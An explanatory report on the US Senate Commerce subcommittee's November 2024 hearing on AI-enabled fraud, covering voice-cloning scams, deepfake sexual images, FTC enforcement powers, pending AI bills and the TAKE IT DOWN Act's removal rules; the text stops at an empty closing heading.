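# The US Senate Commerce subcommittee's November 2024 hearing on AI-enabled fraud and scams

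## The hearing, its witnesses and the law at the time

On November 19, 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Commerce Committee heard testimony on fraud and abuse committed with generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Four witnesses spoke about scam calls that used a copy of a relative's voice, fake celebrity endorsements and fake sexual images of schoolgirls, and about how companies and Congress might respond. The official record is the committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), numbered S. Hrg. 118-738. It contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements, two letters from outside organisations and the written answers that three of the witnesses submitted afterwards.

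The Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, part of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, held the hearing. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The attendance list also includes the Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Brian Schatz, Tammy Baldwin, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, and the Republican Dan Sullivan. The hearing lasted an hour and three quarters, and senators came and went. Luján took the chair while Hickenlooper left to vote, and Klobuchar and Markey joined by video. Schatz, who does not speak in the transcript, submitted written questions, as did Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee.

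The hearing took place two weeks after Republicans won control of the Senate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that they would take over the Commerce Committee in 2025. In *Senators Hold Hearing on AI Fraud and Scams*, the law firm Mintz counted three weeks left on the Senate's calendar and reasoned that the outgoing majority had cause to hurry, while the incoming one had cause to wait. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed both chambers when the Congress ended in early January.

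### The witnesses and their interests

Hany Farid is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on digital forensics, the examination of images and recordings for signs of manipulation. He also co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops tools to detect deepfakes. These are images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI, typically to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Neither Hickenlooper's introduction nor the biography in Farid's prepared statement mentioned the company, but Farid named it in a written answer to Cantwell. His evidence did little to promote detection tools. He wrote that he saw no obvious path to making them accurate and accessible enough for the average consumer, and he testified that only marking media at the point of creation works at the scale of the internet.

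Justin Brookman directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumer protection laws. He previously worked for a state attorney general and in a small technology unit at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. He asked Congress to give the FTC more staff and wider powers, which Consumer Reports had advocated since at least 2021.

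Mounir Ibrahim, a former US diplomat who served in Damascus, represented Truepic, which sells content provenance technology. This technology attaches a signed record of origin and edits to a photo, video or recording. Truepic sits on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the body responsible for the main technical standard for these records, and supplies the certificates that back the records on images from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Ibrahim had the most obvious commercial stake of the four witnesses. In his written answers, he proposed grants and tax incentives for companies that invest in fraud prevention technology, and public money for government agencies to adopt it.

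Dorota Mani, an educator and entrepreneur, testified as the mother of a 14-year-old girl. Boys at the girl's high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had used AI to make sexually explicit images of her and other girls. Mani was campaigning for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill on such images.

No social media company, bank, telephone company or large AI developer sent a witness. The senators therefore heard much about what such firms should do, but nothing from the firms themselves about cost or feasibility. The closest thing to a response was a letter supporting federal legislation on sexual images, which Microsoft signed with two advocacy organisations.

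### Predictive and generative AI

Farid began by dividing AI into predictive and generative branches. Predictive AI estimates things such as which film a viewer will like, who will default on a loan, or who will reoffend if released on bail. Generative AI creates content. Predictive systems find patterns in historical data and repeat them, so a hiring tool trained on biased decisions will keep making them. Farid suggested regulating these systems according to the stakes, treating film recommendations differently from decisions about liberty, money or employment. Markey returned to predictive AI when he asked Brookman to endorse his AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to review their algorithms for bias. Nearly all the rest of the hearing concerned generative AI.

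Farid's prepared statement explains two ways in which generative systems make images. A generative adversarial network consists of two competing neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator starts from random pixels and produces an image, such as a face. The discriminator compares it with a large collection of real faces and, if it can distinguish the image from them, sends back feedback that the generator uses in its next attempt. This repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference. The results look real, but the user has little control over them. Newer diffusion models give more control. During training, the developers add visual noise to each of billions of captioned images until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. It can then produce an image that matches a written description.

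Two kinds of video deepfake recur in the testimony. In a lip-sync deepfake, software alters a speaker's mouth to fit a new audio track, which can make a celebrity appear to promote a product without their knowledge. In a face-swap deepfake, one person's face replaces another's. Farid called this the most common type in nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person, authentic or AI-made, created or shared without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" comes from the alias of a Reddit user who made such images in 2017.

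Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a person's voice from only a short recording. Criminals use it mainly in impostor scams, in which the caller or writer pretends to be a relative, an employer, a company or an official.

### The law in force

Fraud was already illegal, with or without AI, as Brookman and Farid both said. Scammers are often anonymous and abroad, and it was still unsettled who else was legally responsible and what the authorities could make those parties pay.

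For businesses, the main federal rule was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. As Brookman set out the law in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, a practice is unfair when it meets three conditions:

- it causes consumers substantial injury;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A company can fail this test because of what its customers do. The FTC won a case against Qchex, a service that let people print cheques on any bank account number without checking that the account was theirs. Brookman applied the same reasoning to AI tools. Someone who hears a convincing copy of a grandchild's voice can do little to avoid being deceived, so most of the argument is about the third condition, whether the tool's benefits outweigh the harm. A tool used mainly for deception has few benefits, and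 its maker should do more to prevent misuse or perhaps not offer it at all. A general chatbot is a harder case, because its developer would have to anticipate an enormous range of abuses and might block good uses while trying to prevent them. Brookman stressed that this is not strict liability, because the FTC steps in only when a company neglects precautions that cost less than the harm they would have prevented.

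His claim that voice cloning has hardly any good uses was his weak point. Farid's statement describes how Representative Jennifer Wexton, who had lost the full use of her voice to illness, addressed the House using an AI version of it. There is still a case for precautions. Brookman favoured requiring the person whose voice is copied to read out a statement of consent first, which would stop many scammers while preventing few patients from using the technology.

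Even a clear violation could cost an offender little. The FTC could not impose fines for most violations of Section 5, though Brookman said every state attorney general has that power. The agency had long used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to recover consumers' losses, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. Federal Trade Commission* that the section did not authorize this. The FTC still had some other ways to get consumers repaid, but Brookman told the senators that it often could not make a fraudster return even the stolen money. Members of both parties had said they wanted to restore the power, but Congress had not done so.

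The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group in Washington, faulted the FTC for leaving its powers unused. In a letter that Hickenlooper entered into the record, CAIDP said it had filed a complaint with the FTC in March 2023, alleging that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by releasing products without sufficient safeguards. That July the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. Sixteen months later there was still no result, and CAIDP asked the subcommittee to press the agency to finish and issue an order. Brookman, by contrast, thought the agency had too few powers and too few people. They could both be right, since a shortage of staff might well slow an investigation. But *AMG Capital* does not explain the delay, because the ruling concerned money and CAIDP wanted an order on safeguards.

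Section 230, a 1996 law, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It also lets them remove material in good faith without becoming legally responsible for the rest. Farid wanted Congress to amend the law so that platforms would face some liability and design for safety from the start. Mani also asked for reform, but wanted to keep the good-faith provision unchanged. Brookman wrote that Section 230 often immunises platforms that host illegal content, but also that platforms probably have a duty under Section 5 to look for fraudulent AI content and remove it. He did not explain how platforms could be held to that duty despite the immunity.

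The states had moved faster than Congress, but unevenly. Hickenlooper showed a map of the states with laws on AI in elections, NCII or other AI-made media, called the result a patchwork and asked for a consistent federal approach. Farid wrote that only a handful of states had acted against deepfakes. Brookman, citing two counts from 2024, wrote that more than half had banned the use of AI to make nonconsensual pornographic images, and his figure is better supported. Fewer states had laws on other subjects. Tennessee and California had restricted digital replicas of real people, and Colorado had passed the first broad law on bias in high-stakes AI decisions. Twenty states had general privacy laws, but there was no federal one.

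### Three general AI bills and their fate

Hickenlooper named five bipartisan bills that he hoped to see "passed into law in the coming weeks". Two of them, the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the COPIED Act, dealt directly with fake media. The committee had not yet considered the COPIED Act, which covered labels for AI-made content. The other three bills were about AI in general. In its letter, CAIDP urged the Senate to pass those three and a House bill, the CREATE AI Act, before the session ended. It also complained that many of the AI bills moving through Congress would give the industry money and resources but require little accountability in return.

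The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act came closest to addressing that complaint. According to Mintz's summary, the bill would have required disclosure of AI-generated content and reports on "high-impact" systems, such as those used in decisions about housing, jobs, credit or health care. It would also have funded federal research on content provenance. The committee formally sent it to the full Senate on December 18, 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024). FastDemocracy's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), lists its placement on the Senate calendar that day as the last action. The bill lapsed about two weeks later and appears to have had no successor.

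Hickenlooper's own bill, written with the West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito, was the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act. Developers often vouch for the safety of their own systems. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check such claims, much as auditors check a company's accounts. It lapsed as well, but the two senators reintroduced it on July 31, 2025, as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2615* (2025), which went to the Commerce Committee. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) showed no further action.

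The Future of AI Innovation Act had the widest scope and met the most resistance. It would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, which would write voluntary standards and run a programme for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products are built on. When the committee approved the bill in the summer of 2024, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who would soon become chairman, tried to remove the institute from it (DLA Piper, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) again lists the committee's report of December 18 as the last action.

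The institute continued after the bill lapsed, and in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). On February 26, 2026, Cantwell, Hickenlooper, Blackburn and the Indiana Republican Todd Young introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would establish the renamed centre in law. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, also lists shared test facilities with the national laboratories, prize competitions and public datasets. Like the VET AI Act, the bill relies on voluntary standards, so neither would require a voice-cloning company to change its product.

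In early September 2026, PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed the bill as "Introduced", the first stage. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had advanced the House's own version in June, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte to write the centre into law. Cantwell, by then the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was still publishing principles for AI regulation in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

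## Voice cloning and other scams

In the "grandparent scam," which predates AI, a caller poses as a grandchild who has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. Scammers could once do only a rough imitation of the grandchild, but voice cloning can give them a convincing one. The testimony printed by the Senate Commerce Committee describes such a call from beginning to end.

### How a family-emergency call works

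To clone a voice, a scammer first needs a recording of it. Farid wrote that 30 seconds of speech was enough. At the hearing he said about 20 seconds, and he expected the figure to fall to ten and then five. The recording can come from a video on social media or from a phone on the next table in a café. The scammer also needs to know whom to call and what to say. Data brokers, which compile and sell personal information, offer people's locations, interests and the names of their family members. Brookman said that California's register lists about 600 such companies.

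The scammer then uploads the recording to a cloning service and supplies a script for the voice to read. The cloned voice may only need to speak briefly. Brookman's statement to the Senate Commerce Committee quotes members of Consumer Reports who had received such calls. A parent in Minnesota heard what sounded like their daughter crying before a supposed officer took over. When a member in Indiana was doubtful, the caller offered to let "Nate" say a few words.

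Scammers also rely on urgency and secrecy. A member in Massachusetts, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, fell for a scammer posing as a nephew, who knew family details and pleaded with the member not to call the nephew's father, which would have exposed the fraud. Finally, the scammer asks for a payment that is hard to reverse, such as a wire transfer, gift cards or cryptocurrency. Brookman said that credit cards offer good protection in the United States and that payment apps offer much less. One New York member went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam.

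Luján described the case of Gary Schildhorn, whom the Senate Aging Committee's *Modern Scams* (2023) lists as an attorney and "intended scam victim". Schildhorn heard what seemed to be his son pleading from jail and nearly sent $9,000 to a fake public defender.

These accounts depend on what frightened people heard over the phone, and some of the callers may have been impostors who used no AI. The accounts are more reliable about how the calls fail, usually because the target checks the story some other way. The Minnesota parent saw on a location app that the daughter was at home. When a caller demanded $50,000 from a mother for her supposedly kidnapped daughter, she phoned her husband and learned that the girl was safe. Klobuchar told of a father who grew suspicious because his son, a Marine, was not allowed to phone from where he was stationed.

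### Phishing, company fraud and fake endorsements

AI also makes written fraud cheaper. In spear phishing, the scammer tailors a message to one recipient, using details such as an employer or a recent purchase. Brookman cited research by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, who found that generative AI cut the cost of producing such a message from $4.60 to 12 cents. These figures cover only the cost of producing messages, so they do not show that losses will grow in proportion.

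Companies lose far more in a single fraud. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid $25 million after a video conference in which fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as the company's chief financial officer. Farid listed two earlier frauds that used only a cloned voice and took $243,000 from a British company in 2019 and $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020. Like the family calls, these frauds exploit trust in a familiar person, but their targets have the authority to move large sums.

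Other scams use fake celebrity endorsements. Cantwell described an 82-year-old retiree who saw a deepfake video of Elon Musk promoting an investment. The retiree opened an account with $248 and eventually lost more than $690,000.

### What listeners can hear

Farid wrote that people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time and recognised a voice as AI-generated only 60% of the time. He credited "a recent study" without mentioning that he was one of its three authors. In that study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States from recordings. They recruited 604 listeners online and divided them between two tests.

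In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial.

| What the listener heard | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11% |

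Farid's 80% comes from the middle row. The bottom row shows that listeners did not simply answer "same" to everything.

In the second test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Because they mistook a third of the real voices for AI, someone who relies on their ear could hang up on a relative in real trouble.

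Fakes could be easier or harder to detect on a real call than in the experiment. The listeners did not know the speakers and heard clips averaging about five seconds, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice and can keep the caller talking. But the listeners were also calm and paying close attention, and a telephone line degrades the sound, which Farid told Klobuchar makes fakes harder to detect. Longer clips improved accuracy, so Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing the caller out with open-ended questions. Their follow-up test of that idea had only 30 listeners and was inconclusive. Earlier experiments with less advanced cloning had found accuracy of 70% to 80%, and the ElevenLabs product used in this one is now two years old. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) notes that the study has since appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

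### How much money is lost, and how much of it to AI

Blackburn said that losses to scams had risen by $1 billion in a year, to $10 billion, and that AI was driving much of the increase. The total is for 2023 and comes from the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of consumer complaints. It covers all fraud, with or without AI, so it cannot show that AI drove much of the increase.

Brookman's figures are narrower but also include scams that did not use AI, such as ordinary phone calls from people pretending to be tax officials. The FTC's database received 853,935 reports of impostor scams in 2023, with losses of $2.7 billion. Only 21% of the reports involved a loss, and the average loss among those was about $15,000.

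Luján cited a much larger estimate from a 2024 FTC report, that older consumers lost $61 billion in a year. That is six times the $10 billion in losses that people of all ages reported to the FTC, so it must include a very large allowance for unreported fraud. Some allowance is reasonable, and Brookman told Luján that the $10 billion figure "probably massively understates" the problem. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of victims who complain, and it is not comparable to a count of reported losses. In a written answer, Brookman gave a far lower figure from the FBI, which found that older Americans lost more than $3.4 billion to scams in 2023, up 11% from the year before.

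None of these figures separates AI-enabled fraud from other fraud. The only figure in the record that does is a forecast from Deloitte's Center for Financial Services, quoted by Cantwell, that generative AI could lead to $40 billion in US fraud losses in 2027. Losses have kept rising since the hearing. Legis1, a political news service, reported that online scam losses were 26% higher in 2025 than in 2024, but it didn't say who compiled the figures or how much of the loss involved AI.

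In a nationally representative Consumer Reports survey from April 2024, nearly 9% of respondents said they had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. Among people who had encountered an attempt, the share who lost money was 33% for Black Americans, 30% for Hispanic Americans and 13% for white Americans. Markey asked whether AI scams would follow the same pattern, and Brookman thought they would. That is plausible, but the survey covered digital scams in general, not AI scams specifically.

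### Should the makers of the tools be responsible?

Brookman told the senators that scammers are "a dime a dozen" but that many of them use the same few products. He wanted the FTC to use its existing power over unfair practices to pursue companies whose tools serve mainly to deceive. In nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005, the agency had held that a company must anticipate how attackers will abuse its systems. His closest precedent was Qchex, a cheque-printing service that a court permanently shut down in 2009. The court also made its operators give up their gains.

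His AI example was Rytr, a writing assistant with a feature that turned a little input into any number of detailed customer reviews with invented anecdotes. The FTC brought the case in September 2024 as one of five actions in Operation AI Comply. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* explains that three of the five concerned deceptive business opportunities, and Brookman said another was against a company that had exaggerated what its AI could do. Only the Rytr case tested his argument about toolmakers. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from offering services likely to help users write false reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

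ChatGPT could do the same thing. Brookman reported that it readily wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a Washington restaurant. He still treated it more leniently because it has many other uses, and he noted that OpenAI already assessed some risks, including unauthorised voice generation. But he thought OpenAI should do more about obvious abuses, such as requests that contain the words "fake reviews".

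The FTC has since rejected his reading of the Rytr case. On December 22, 2025, its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, set the order aside, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC concluded that the original complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review past orders for such burdens. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman when the order was set aside, had dissented from it in 2024. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) summarises his argument that Section 5 does not prohibit a product merely because someone might use it to deceive.

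Brookman had not claimed that it did. His threshold was a product used mainly for harm, not one that somebody might misuse. But he had little evidence of how people use these products. At the hearing he guessed that perhaps one in 30 uses of voice cloning was good. A customer can use a review generator to draft an honest review. Consumer Reports itself acknowledges in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that voice cloning helps with audio editing and narration. It also helps patients such as Representative Wexton. The Qchex judgment still stands, but the FTC no longer has an order against an AI company that rests on the same reasoning.

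At the time of the hearing, Consumer Reports was testing how well six voice-cloning companies guarded against misuse, and it published the results in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got around this by playing the audio from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript asked for a spoken statement of consent, the safeguard Brookman had recommended to the senators, but Consumer Reports judged that users could easily bypass this too.

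The test measured how easy it is to clone a voice without permission, not how often criminals use these six services. It showed that a consent statement needs a reliable check that a live person is speaking. A strict version of that check would need an exception for patients who have lost their voices and have only old recordings.

ElevenLabs responded that it screens customers and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. This blocking may help against fake endorsements, but it does not stop scammers from cloning the voice of someone who isn't famous to deceive their family.

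Farid favoured customer identity checks like those at banks. The checks would make it clear to users that they are not anonymous and help investigators trace a clone to its maker. Consumer Reports later recommended such checks too, along with collecting credit card details, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*. Claburn reported in The Register that four of the six companies asked only for a name and an email address. Identity checks would make fraud harder but not end it, because a determined scammer can switch to open-source software, which runs without any company's supervision.

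### Protecting people when the tools have no safeguards

The simplest defence the witnesses offered was a family code word, which a caller must give before anyone sends money. It works however good the voice clone is. Farid preferred such habits to teaching people the signs of a fake, because those signs soon disappear and leave people with a false sense of security. Consumer Reports also supported Take9, a campaign that urges people to pause for nine seconds before responding to an urgent request. Both measures work only if a frightened person remembers them in time. Brookman therefore also wanted the law to protect app payments more like credit card payments, which would help people even after they had been deceived.

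Farid doubted that telephone companies could stop the calls on their networks. He said they had not managed to stop ordinary spam, and that listening for fakes would mean monitoring private conversations. Carriers can still face penalties. Lingo Telecom was fined $1 million, according to Barrington and colleagues, for transmitting robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. A call to one grandparent leaves much less to investigate than those robocalls, which reached tens of thousands of people.

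Brookman argued for a stronger FTC that could fine offenders and recover victims' money. As part of his argument, he noted that the agency had the equivalent of 1,292 full-time employees for both consumer protection and competition, down from 1,746 in 1979, while the economy had grown nearly threefold. He said the agency had reported the day before the hearing that it had returned much less money to consumers than in the previous year because of its reduced powers. In May 2025, Brookman (2025) was still referring senators to Consumer Reports' 2021 appeal to restore those powers.

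The witnesses disagreed about whether a privacy law would help prevent scams. Blackburn hoped that a federal standard would let people protect themselves online, and Brookman argued that scams work better when the scammer has personal data. Farid called the lack of a privacy law inexcusable but doubted that one would have helped. He said that Americans' data was already out and could not be recalled, and that no privacy law could keep scammers from getting 20 seconds of someone's voice.

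He was right about the voice, but the call also depends on personal details, and those go out of date. Brookman's example was a scammer who knows you went to a baseball game three weeks ago and says you have won a prize. A law that stopped brokers from collecting such facts would weaken next year's scams even if it did nothing about old records. Brookman wanted companies to collect only what they need to provide the service a customer requested, so nobody would have to send opt-out requests to 600 brokers.

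### What has changed since the hearing

Hickenlooper praised the FTC for a new rule against impersonating government agencies and businesses, including with AI. The agency was considering extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals, which would include scammers who pose as a grandchild. It had not done so by March 2025, when Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (2025) collected more than 68,000 signatures for a petition asking the FTC to protect everyone from voice deepfakes. The petition noted that no federal law specifically prohibited cloning someone's voice without their consent.

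The Senate Aging Committee, chaired by Florida Republican Rick Scott, took up the subject again on July 29, 2026. According to Legis1, Deborah Del Mastro of California described how AI-generated content had deceived people into buying products, and other witnesses said that AI had made existing scams more effective and easier to carry out. This time, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association represented the banks. The association called for companies in different industries to share more information and for banks to remain free to use AI against fraud. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said that technology companies too often escape accountability while losses climb.

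Scott had introduced four bills with colleagues from both parties. One would study the threats AI poses to older people, and another would create a single federal website for reporting scams. The third would expand grants and training for police who investigate elder fraud, and the fourth would require the FBI to write a national strategy. As Legis1 describes them, none would require voice-cloning companies to verify consent. The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published that March, also favoured stronger law enforcement against AI scams and advised Congress to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator.

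## Sexual deepfakes and the duty to remove them

Unlike a scam call, which is over in minutes, a fake sexual image can circulate for years. Dorota Mani therefore most wanted the senators to pass a law that would make websites remove such images quickly.

### The Westfield and Texas cases

The boys who made the fake images at Westfield High School in 2023 were in the same year as Mani's daughter. The school told the family it could do little because it had no AI policy and no state or federal law to rely on. A lawyer told them the same. Mani testified that the school had offered her daughter counselling. She confirmed to Sullivan that the punishment was a suspension of about a day. The boys stayed at the school and kept playing for its teams.

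Missing laws do not fully explain this. Mani herself pointed out that every school has a code of conduct and each administration decides how to apply it. Federal law on child sexual abuse material also covered some computer-generated images of minors, and Farid thought it should be sufficient. But the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual exploitation, saw gaps in that law and wanted Congress to criminalise distributing nude and exploitative images of children, whether real or AI-made.

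Neither Mani nor her daughter ever saw the images. To show why removal mattered, Mani described a girl in Texas and her mother, who spent eight months asking Snapchat to take images down. The images were removed within about 24 hours after their senator, Ted Cruz, contacted the company himself. Sullivan, who had made similar calls for people in Alaska, said removal should not require a senator's help. Mani said it should not require a law either, but Sullivan thought some companies needed one.

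Mani valued removal above the other remedies because more victims could use it. Many families cannot afford a lawsuit, and some victims do not want a prosecution for cultural, religious or personal reasons. Removal gives a victim back some control over her image and lets her move on, which may be all she wants.

### How common is it?

Farid and Ibrahim both cited a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries by Umbach and three co-authors (2024). In it, 2.2% of respondents said they were victims of sexual deepfakes and 1.8% said they were perpetrators. The survey dates from mid-2023, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

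Both percentages are for deepfake pornography, as Ibrahim said. Farid presented them as figures for NCII in general, which is much more common. In another multinational survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of image-based sexual abuse. Threats were the most common form, and digitally altered images were the least common.

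Farid called the 2.2% figure "surely a lower bound" because victims may not know about the images and perpetrators may not admit to making them. He is probably right, and the tools have improved since 2023. He wrote that inserting someone into a sexual image once took thousands of pictures and now takes one.

Klobuchar's figures are less reliable. She said that in 2016 one in 25 Americans had been victims of "revenge porn" or of threats to publish it, and that eight years later the figure was one in eight. She did not name her sources, but the numbers match two surveys from 2016 and 2017. The research institute Data & Society found 4% among about 3,000 US internet users aged 15 and over. A year later, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that runs a helpline for victims, found about one in eight among some 3,000 adult Facebook users. If these are her sources, the difference comes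 more from who answered and what the researchers asked than from any growth over eight years.

She also said that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography. This matches the share that the company Deeptrace found in 2019, when it counted about 14,700 deepfake videos and AI image generators were not yet widely available. The percentage reflects how people used deepfake videos at the time and doesn't measure how many people they harmed.

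NCMEC had received more than 10,000 reports of AI-made child sexual exploitation material in two years. These were a tiny share of its workload, which included 36 million reports of all kinds in 2023 alone. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) links the growth of this abuse to generative AI, which lets people with hardly any technical skill make realistic images.

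### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes criminal

Cruz and Klobuchar's bill proposed a new federal crime and required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images. Hickenlooper told the hearing that the bill would make it an offence "to create or distribute" these images. As enacted, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) bans publishing them or threatening to publish them, but not making them. Klobuchar had correctly described the bill at the hearing as a ban on publication.

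A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate but keeps it to himself does not break the Act, though he may break other laws. The Act does not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending the image to a few friends in a private chat would count.

The ban covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are AI-made or altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

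- the person did not consent to the publication of the forgery or, for a real image, could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained it;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed in public or commercially what the image shows;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

For an image of a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, which could be harder in some cases. In a joint letter with Microsoft and NCMEC, CCRI complained that many state laws let offenders escape punishment if they acted for profit or to impress others. The Act avoids that problem when the victim is an adult, because proof of actual harm is enough, but not when the victim is a child.

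The maximum prison terms depend on the victim's age and, for threats, on whether the image is real.

| Offence | Adult victim | Minor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake image | 18 months | 30 months |

### How the 48-hour rule works

The Act requires platforms to offer a clearly explained way to request removal. The person in the image, or someone she authorises, must send a written request with four things:

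- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact information.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any "known identical copies". That wording may not cover cropped or edited copies, and it does not clearly require the platform to block future uploads.

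Farid wanted companies to go further and share a database of known NCII, as they already did for child sexual abuse material, so that an image removed from one site could not reappear on another. Such a database stores fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from the images. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed a fingerprinting system, PhotoDNA, in 2009. In 2024 Microsoft donated a version to StopNCII.org, a service for adults who want to keep their intimate images offline, and began testing the use of that service's database to filter Bing's image results.

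The FTC enforces the removal duty. The Act treats a failure to comply as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek fines, which it cannot do for most violations of Section 5. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that ignores their removal requests.

This rule would have suited the Texas family, who had the images and knew where they were, but Mani's family had never seen the images and could not have told a platform where to find them, so it would have done little for them.

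### Objections to the removal rule

Free-speech advocates warn that the 48-hour deadline invites misuse and censorship (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. A platform that is unsure about an image is therefore safer deleting it.

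The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person who posted the image little protection. Unlike US copyright law, which has a similar removal procedure, it does not let the uploader contest a removal with a counter-notice, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. Its removal section also lacks the criminal section's exception for matters of public concern, so a politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy image whose publication would not be a crime. President Trump added to these worries in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

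Supporters can answer that a request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith. They can also say that delay hurts victims most, because an image that stays up during a dispute can reach everyone they know. In their letter, Microsoft, NCMEC and CCRI said platforms must act once someone notifies them. These are good reasons to remove an image before investigating, but they don't justify denying the uploader any appeal. A platform could keep the image down while it reviewed a counter-notice, with little harm to real victims.

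CCRI itself later turned against the bill's removal provision, criticising it in 2025 as vague, overbroad and lacking safeguards against false reports, though it welcomed the criminal ban. It also objected to an exemption for people who publish intimate images of themselves. An abusive former partner who appears in an image with the victim might try to use this exemption.

The Act also creates a problem for encrypted messaging, because it exempts email and broadband providers but not private messaging services. With end-to-end encryption, the provider cannot read what users send, so it cannot search their messages for an image or its copies. Critics fear that providers will weaken encryption to comply. The Act can arguably be read more narrowly, since it covers services that mainly provide a "forum" for users' content and punishes only a failure to comply "reasonably", but an explicit exemption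 would have been clearer.

### From bill to enforcement

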